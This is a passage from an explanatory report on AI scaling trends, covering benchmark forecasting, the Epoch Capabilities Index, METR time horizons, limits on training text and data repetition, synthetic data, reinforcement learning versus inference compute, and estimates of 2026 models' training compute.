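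Within one developer's controlled experiments, compute alone can work. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

to 12 benchmarks, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. This is the same curve as in the multi-step example. Models trained at 20 tokens per parameter with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of two percentage points. The error reached 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within five points of chance, so their fit cannot tell a developer when a task now at chance will start to improve.

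Forecasts are less reliable when the target model uses far more compute than the smaller models they are based on. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that predictions on one benchmark were useful when the smaller models were within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, and unreliable beyond that. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used substitute measures instead of raw accuracy and made close predictions across a factor of about 18 in compute.

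Finished products are harder to predict than base models because developers train them further after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. Curves fitted to older models still described newer ones on four of six benchmarks, but the mathematics curve kept moving up as improved methods produced higher scores from the same pretraining compute. These comparisons covered only the range of compute already observed, so they show how well the curves hold up over time but provide little evidence about larger models.

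### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark is too hard at first and too easy soon afterwards. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joins many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's capability, δ the benchmark's difficulty and s a slope for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 5, a model half a unit better scores 92%, and one a full unit better scores 99%. The second half-unit hardly shows on that benchmark, but it can show on a harder one. Ho and colleagues fitted all the values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took several of the same tests tie the scale together.

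Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) show the best score rising from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142.3 (OpenAI's o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). It has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly double the earlier rate. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration in their own data, but their procedure also detected one in 38% of simulated histories that had none. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, about 16 points a year, came after their analysis and fits the faster rate.

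The index is least reliable for the highest-scoring models, because the hardest benchmarks have few high scores from which to estimate their difficulty. It also compresses different skills into one number. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their index scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

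### METR's time horizon

METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and run each model on the same tasks. They then fit an S-shaped curve relating each model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

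*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onward, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March 2026, METR published a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the exact rate is uncertain.

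The multi-step example may explain why this measure grows so fast. If every step has the same chance of failing, halving that chance roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, from 69 steps at 99% per step to 138 at 99.5%. The horizon therefore grows exponentially if the error rate keeps falling by a steady percentage. But halving Chinchilla's reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, and no developer increases compute that much every few months, so success on long tasks must be improving for reasons beyond lower pretraining loss.

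The measure becomes unreliable when models can do nearly every task in the test. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs enough tasks that are long enough for the model to fail. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

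### Do the two measures follow the logarithm of compute?

The ECI and compute have both risen for years, so a correlation between them cannot show how much of the gain came from compute. Ho and colleagues compared models from the same family, built with the same methods and data. For each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, they fitted a straight line relating the capability of four models to the logarithm of their training compute. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units on their capability scale, but the slope for LLaMA 2 was about 1.7 times that for LLaMA 3.1. These twelve models support a rough straight-line relationship over the range they cover, but cannot establish one for frontier models.

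The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. At the average LLaMA slope, compute would need to have grown 26-fold every year to produce that gain alone, so better methods and data must account for much of it.

The evidence for the time horizon is less direct. Ho and colleagues fitted the logarithm of the horizon to their capability score, not to compute, and got an R² of 0.85. Combining this with their fit of the score to compute implies that ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about four, with a range of 2.8 to 5.5 across LLaMA families. Both fits have error, and combining them assumes that extra pretraining lengthens the horizon as much as any other improvement that raises the score by the same amount.

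Neither measure is a scale of usefulness. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty in the ECI's formula doesn't change the predicted scores, nor does doubling those values and halving the slopes. The zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues chose different ones from those Epoch AI chose for the published index. This makes percentage differences between models meaningless. GPT-5 is 66% above GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' scale and 19% above it on the published one.

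Time horizons are measured in units of time, but the 61-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 does not imply that GPT-5 does 61 times as much useful work. A model's usefulness depends heavily on how often the user can tolerate failure. If failures were equally likely at every step, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about five hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%.

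## What happens when good training text runs short?

Chinchilla's advice assumes that developers can always find more text. If training compute grows fourfold in a year, the compute-optimal amount of text doubles. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows only 3%. At some point developers have to reuse text, generate new text or get models to learn more from each token.

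### How much text is there?

The most widely used estimate of how much text the indexed web holds comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

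Much web text is spam, duplicated or otherwise poor. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. They then raised their estimate by up to a factor of five, because a model can train on the same text several times, which gave an effective stock of roughly 400 trillion tokens.

The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public list of training sets, gives about 40 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3, both released in 2025. Such counts can include repeated text. OLMo 2 32B, for example, reached its 6 trillion tokens by going through its training data one and a half times. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), gives only a broad range for the frontier models of 2026, from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

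Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and Villalobos and colleagues projected that a single training run would use the whole effective stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal run of that size would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The 2025 models fit the projection reasonably well, since 40 trillion tokens growing 2.4-fold a year would reach 400 trillion around the end of 2027. If developers train on more text than is compute-optimal, as they often do to make models cheaper to run, the date comes about a year earlier.

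Good training text runs short earlier in some areas than in others. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists mathematics, medicine, high-quality code and languages other than English. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) holds that limits on data quantity and quality already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs.

There is also no easy new supply of human text. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social media hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and training on it would seriously violate users' privacy.

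### Training on the same text again

Repetition is the simplest remedy. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repeated text is worth and replaced D in Chinchilla's formula with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. However many passes the model makes, D_eff never exceeds U(1 + R*). Villalobos and colleagues take from this study a maximum gain of between 3 and 15 times the unique text. Setting R* to 15, near the top of that range, gives:

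| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of U | Value of one more pass, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 36% |
| 64 | 15.8 | 1% |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much text. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, four passes cut the data penalty by 38%, compared with 40% for fresh text. Further passes help less and less because the model has already learned the patterns that its text shares with other text. What remains is mostly details specific to individual documents, which don't help it predict new ones. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in computer code let developers scale by a further factor of two.

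### When repetition does harm

In the formula above, extra passes eventually stop helping but never hurt. In practice, they can raise the loss on new text because the model starts to memorise its training text, which is called overfitting. For *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. They fitted Chinchilla's formula to the single-pass runs and used it to predict the loss of the multi-pass runs as if every token were new. The gap between predicted and actual loss grew faster than the number of repeats and was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets.

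The simplest version of their law adds one term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P · R · N/U

Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, and the last term is the cost of overfitting, with P fitted to the runs. A version with four fitted constants matches the data more closely. Lovelace and colleagues tested it by training the model that each law picks out as best for a given budget. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, they got:

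| Law used to choose the model | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The losses in the last two rows differ by about 0.09 nats. The Chinchilla choice had reached a perplexity of 18.95 with half the compute, so doubling the compute and following the same rule made the model worse.

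Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised using smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants, which the earlier team took from Chinchilla's runs instead of fitting them to its own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in its single-pass results, and refitting them raised this to 99%.

Developers can avoid much of the overfitting with stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each update and makes memorising harder. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. On 250 million unique tokens, more than tripling the compute lowered perplexity only from 23.38 to 23.13 at the usual setting, but from 22.93 to 20.34 at the stronger one. Strong weight decay raises the loss when all the text is new, so it helps only when text is scarce relative to compute.

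### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues, at Stanford, asked how low the loss could go if a developer had only 200 million tokens of web text and any amount of compute. With standard settings, more compute soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes for each. When they also tuned weight decay, the best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and the loss fell steadily with size:

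L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is in billions of parameters. By this fit, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43. Kim and colleagues reached a loss below 3.43 by training three 300-million-parameter models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. The fitted limit for an unlimited number of these models was 3.34, or 3.27 with settings tuned for the group. One explanation is that a single model learns only some of the useful features in its text, and separately trained models learn different ones.

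Increasing both the number of models and their size gave the best result. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the estimated limit of this approach. Distilling eight models into one with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the group's benefit, so the gains are also usable in practice.

Chinchilla's rule gives a model of 10 million parameters for 200 million tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter model took about 1,100 times as much compute to train, because it was 140 times bigger and made eight passes over the text. The experiments were also tiny by current standards, using 1/200,000 as many tokens as Llama 4 Scout. Kim and colleagues repeated them with more text, and their fitted curves predict that the saving persists, but the 5.17 figure was not measured on frontier models.

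### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model that trains on its own unfiltered output learns nothing new about the world. Synthetic data helps when another source adds information, or when extra computation brings out patterns that ordinary training missed.

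In mathematics, programming and games, developers can produce new training data by having a model attempt many problems, testing the answers automatically and training on the ones that pass. The tests add information by identifying which answers are correct. Patel describes reinforcement learning as this kind of data production, and points out that the model must already have some chance of finding the answer. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, each correct example takes about 1,000 attempts on average.

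Ordinary prose usually has no checker. The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes how Yang and colleagues (2025) got more out of existing documents. They found pairs of related documents in a corpus, trained a model to write one from the other, and added its output to the training text. Models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters trained on this expanded text did better than models trained on repeated passes over the corpus. They also achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times as much unique text.

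Synthetic data can help even if it doesn't resemble language. According to the same essay, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens describing grids of cells that change according to hidden rules. The model then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one trained from scratch, and its perplexity was up to 6% lower. This preparation worked better than preparation with ten times as many tokens of web text, apparently because the model had practised inferring a rule from context.

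Training on model output can also make a model worse, especially over several generations. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in one document in 10,000, and a model that has learned this exact frequency writes 10,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case a successor trained only on those documents could not learn it. Each repetition removes more rare material, so the text becomes uniform and unrealistic. Keeping human text in the mixture reduces the problem. Forethought reports that purely synthetic data still often does worse than mixtures with some human data, so synthetic text is currently more a supplement to human text than a replacement for it.

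### Why do people need so much less?

People can learn from far less data than language models use. Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as large, and at the upper end of Patel's range the ratio approaches a million. He concludes that recent progress has come mainly from more and better data, with little improvement in how much models learn from each example.

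Critics reply that evolution has prepared the brain, so people do not start from nothing. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the terabytes of parameters in a frontier model. Evolution could still have supplied good learning rules and goals, which take up much less space.

People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that this sensory data, counted in tokens, could match or exceed a frontier model's training set. But both Patel and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes point out that people born blind or deaf miss much of this data and have the same general intelligence. The amount of sensory data is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in sample efficiency.

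Prior knowledge better explains why people need less data than models do. Patel's essay cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game. People who had finished the original in under two minutes needed more than 20 minutes to finish the disguised version. An adult learning to drive also draws on years of experience that a new network lacks. Language models can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in a prompt, and some readers of the essay think this is a fairer comparison to human learning than pretraining is.

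Patel's strongest evidence is that even after pretraining, developers still pay hundreds of experts for examples of each skill they want a model to have, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers. Byrnes adds that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after 18 years' worth of general experience from videos, books and virtual worlds. The million-fold figure exaggerates the gap between people and models by ignoring prior knowledge, but these comparisons suggest a substantial gap remains.

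### How much text can compute replace?

Bigger models learn more from each token, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, compared with Patel's rough figure of 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, size might account for some of the difference. Chinchilla's formula puts a limit on this argument. At the compute-optimal split, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. An infinitely large model has no model penalty, so the data penalty can grow by a factor of (α + β)/α before the loss exceeds its old value. The amount of text can then shrink by a factor of

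((α + β)/α)^(1/β)

This is 8.5 with the published constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones, close to Patel's "factor of ~10" and nowhere near 50,000. The corrected constants also give the price of smaller savings at the same loss:

| Text, compared with the compute-optimal amount | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 1/4 | 17 times | 4.3 times |
| 1/6 | about 450 times | about 75 times |
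| 1/7 | about 240,000 times | about 35,000 times |
| 1/8 | impossible | impossible |

The bottom rows of the table are far outside the range of the runs used to fit the formula. Kim and colleagues' much steeper curve suggests that well-regularised models may need fewer parameters than the table shows when text is scarce, but their curve also has a floor.

Developers can use compute to make up for missing text, but the compute required soon rises rapidly. For up to about four passes, repeated text is nearly as good as new text and takes the same compute to train on. Larger models, strong weight decay and groups of models increase the saving in text, to about fivefold in Kim and colleagues' estimate. If training sets keep growing at their past rate, a fivefold saving would cover just under two years of growth, and the projected shortage date of 2028 already allows for some repetition. Larger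 savings would need better learning algorithms or new data, which developers can already use compute to produce in subjects where answers can be checked automatically.

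## Can reinforcement learning and longer reasoning replace larger training runs?

Until 2024, a developer who wanted a much more capable model usually planned a much larger pretraining run. For o1, released in September 2024, OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and let the model write long chains of reasoning before each reply. Other developers soon followed, and for a while got large gains from a small addition to training compute. But these gains have limits, and much of the compute they require is used only when people run the model.

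### How checking answers teaches a model to reason

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, usually after some extra training on worked examples. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up, in which the model receives 48 mathematics problems at a time and writes 16 attempts at each. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. A program then compares each final answer with the known one.

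Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. It then repeats the cycle with the next problems, thousands of times in a long run.

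Only the final answer is graded, but attempts that split a problem into steps, check a result or abandon a bad idea tend to be right more often, so the model picks up these habits. The habits use more tokens, and reasoning can grow so long that it destabilises training. Khatri and colleagues capped reasoning at about 12,000 tokens in most runs by inserting a phrase that ends the reasoning and starts the answer.

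When reinforcement learning compares each of a model's 16 attempts at a problem with their average score, the model learns nothing if all 16 score the same. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will fail all 16 attempts 98% of the time. Even when an attempt succeeds, the model receives only one score for thousands of tokens of reasoning, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token. Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

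### Spending more compute on each answer

A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token, however hard the question is. Writing out intermediate steps lets it spend more computation on a question, and later tokens can build on the results of earlier steps.

Developers can also have the model try a problem several times. If it solves the problem 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of 16 attempts will be right 81% of the time. The developer still has to identify the right one, which a program can often do for code by running tests. Without a checker, the developer can take the most common answer, but this fails if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. A third use of inference compute is search, in which a program scores several partial solutions, drops the weak ones and extends the rest, much as a chess program does with lines of play.

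Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared using more compute at inference with training a bigger model in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra inference compute let it beat a model 14 times larger using the same total FLOP. On the hardest problems, more pretraining worked better.

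When OpenAI released o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, one for reinforcement-learning compute and one for inference compute. In both, the score rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. Ord estimates from the charts that 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. These are readings by eye, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes.

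### A curve with a ceiling

A score cannot follow a straight line past 100%. To see how it bends, Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of running time on a single chip) training models on mathematics problems. They fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts at held-out problems that the model gets right after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, roughly the value for the final recipe in one comparison, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. The next tenfold increase in compute adds less than 1% of the gain.

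For their largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. The curve also let them separate changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only reach it sooner:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Higher ceiling |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
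| More problems per update | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different loss function from the common DAPO method | Higher ceiling |
| Writing new attempts while the parameters update | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| A different way of averaging or rescaling rewards | Mostly speed |

The effects depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished version, the ceiling barely moved and training mainly became slower. Small experiments can also mislead, because the settings that look best early can fall behind later, as the slower starts in the table show.

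The ceiling is hard to find without a very long run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most runs end before the curve flattens, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits them about as well as a curve that levels off. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) made forecasts across a factor of 100, but for game-playing agents, not language models. They had to rank the agents against one another because raw game scores were too erratic to extrapolate. In one game, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, and they argue that some environments may have no scaling law.

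### Why the pretrained model still matters

In Khatri and colleagues' tests, a much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence more systematically with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles that have one correct solution.

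The pretraining loss of a game-playing model predicted how well it played after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. When the total compute budget was small, the best results came from using nearly all of it for pretraining. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, also learned faster and reached higher scores after longer pretraining.

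Shen and colleagues' results also bear on a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the models' success on a single try. It hardly helped the larger models when they had 16 tries per puzzle, and more pretraining sometimes helped more. On hard puzzles, however, it also led the models to choose correct moves that they had almost never chosen before. The answer seems to depend on the difficulty of the problem, at least in chess.

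### How much pretraining did reasoning replace?

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pretraining compute reasoning methods save. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute, then used it to calculate how much pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across the benchmarks and models they examined, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

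The benefit varied by task. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models gained little at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. They gained most in mathematics, perhaps because its answers are easy to check. Benchmarks are also weighted toward tasks with checkable answers, so the tenfold figure may overstate the benefit in ordinary work.

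Part of the saving in training compute came from using more inference compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without its extended reasoning, which multiplied the number by a further 10 to 20. Ho and Berg credited the training and the longer reasoning with about half of the gain each. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), used the same pair of models but allowed for the extra tokens that the newer one writes even with extended reasoning off. He compared the older model's score with what the newer one would score at the same length, and got a different split:

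| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

All of this relies on one pair of models and assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The older model could not have made good use of such long reasoning without the training, so in a sense reinforcement learning produced the whole gain. Ord's split does show that most of the gain depends on longer reasoning, which users have to pay for with every answer.

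### Paying once or paying every time

A developer trains a model once and can spread that compute over every later answer, while longer reasoning requires extra compute each time. For a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, a 500-token answer takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, and one 30 times as long takes 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

Suppose the longer reasoning improves answers as much as ten times the training compute would. The larger training run uses an extra 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the compute-optimal split, it also makes the model about 3.2 times larger, so a 500-token answer now takes 2.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. That is still 1.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP less than the long answer, so the larger run uses less compute overall after about 2.8 billion answers. A service that gives a billion answers a day would reach that number in three days. A laboratory with only a million hard questions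 would use less compute with longer reasoning. Developers can also adjust the amount of reasoning for each question, which they cannot do with training.

### Ord's case that the cheap gains are ending

Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the training bill, so developers could multiply it many times over at little cost. The table takes pretraining compute as 1 and shows how this changes:

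| Reinforcement-learning compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling total training compute. A chart xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) similarly forecast that reasoning training would soon take as much compute as the largest training runs if it kept growing as fast as it had between OpenAI's o1 and o3, when it rose tenfold within four months. After that, it could grow only about fourfold a year, along with total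 training compute.

Ord also argues that the returns are poor. He reads the o1 charts as showing that it takes 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before, which he equates with roughly 1,000 times the inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, he concludes that one more jump of that size through reinforcement learning alone would take a million times the compute, which nobody can afford once reinforcement learning is as large as pretraining.

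Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord. It accepts that much of the gain comes from longer outputs but questions the 10,000-fold figure, which is based on a few points on charts with unlabelled axes. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with an older method. Doubling the slope halves the number of zeros, so 10,000 would become 100. Those experiments were much smaller than o3's training, and their curves flatten, so 100 is no more dependable than 10,000. Ord's point about the training bill is more reliable because it follows from arithmetic whatever the slope is.

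The reply also disputes that the burden on users will last, since the cost of reaching a given capability has been falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold, which is equivalent to fivefold over a year. Such benchmark results may somewhat overstate the decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Falling costs also do little for users who need the newest capability as soon as it appears.

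Spending per task can rise because models are taking on larger tasks, even if they don't reason longer about the same work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that these larger tasks need more tokens anyway. In another analysis, Redwood Research found that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the horizon has grown. If a user has to pay for two attempts on average, the share is about 6%, plus the cost of finding out which attempt failed. Longer reasoning has become a real expense, but this evidence suggests that models still cost far less than people on such tasks.

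### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In 2025, OpenAI faced the choice between larger training runs and more reinforcement learning and reasoning. In February it released GPT-4.5, which came from a very large pretraining run and disappointed many observers. GPT-5 followed in August and did better on tasks such as coding, although its final training run probably used less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was the first GPT generation to use less training compute than its predecessor.

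In the article's illustrative calculation, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further, and the new reasoning methods could have reached the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of further training. The calculation assumes the tenfold saving in pretraining, so it explains OpenAI's decision but isn't evidence for the saving.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But a larger model needs more compute for every attempt at a problem and for every experiment to find settings that work. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality problems to train on. It had little time because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding.

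Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. Another hundredfold step in pretraining would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP, which he thought would occupy around half of those GPUs for three months. Although GPT-5's final run was smaller, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, with much of it going to experiments.

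Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 because further reinforcement learning would no longer be cheap and large new data centres were about to open.

### How large are the 2026 models?

The companies behind the leading closed models rarely publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. Some estimates are very indirect. For example, Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵, a low-precision figure inferred from its benchmark scores. Using that figure to show that compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular.

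Estimates of reinforcement-learning compute are weaker still. Ord wrote in 2025 that o3 was widely believed to have used well below the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of a large pretraining run for reinforcement learning. A guess in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) put the amount close to that of GPT-4's entire pretraining, after allowing for the lower efficiency of reinforcement learning. The two views differ considerably on how much further reinforcement learning could be scaled up cheaply after o3.

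*My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for each of two 2026 models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The guess starts from 300 megawatts of chips, or about 200,000 H100s, which together perform 4 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. Three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10²⁷. The number of chips, the length of the run and the use of 8-bit arithmetic are assumptions, and halving either of the first two would halve the result. You had expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, so if the guess is right, developers returned to much larger pretraining runs sooner than he thought, while they were still expanding reinforcement learning.

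## Which methods reach the same result with less computation?

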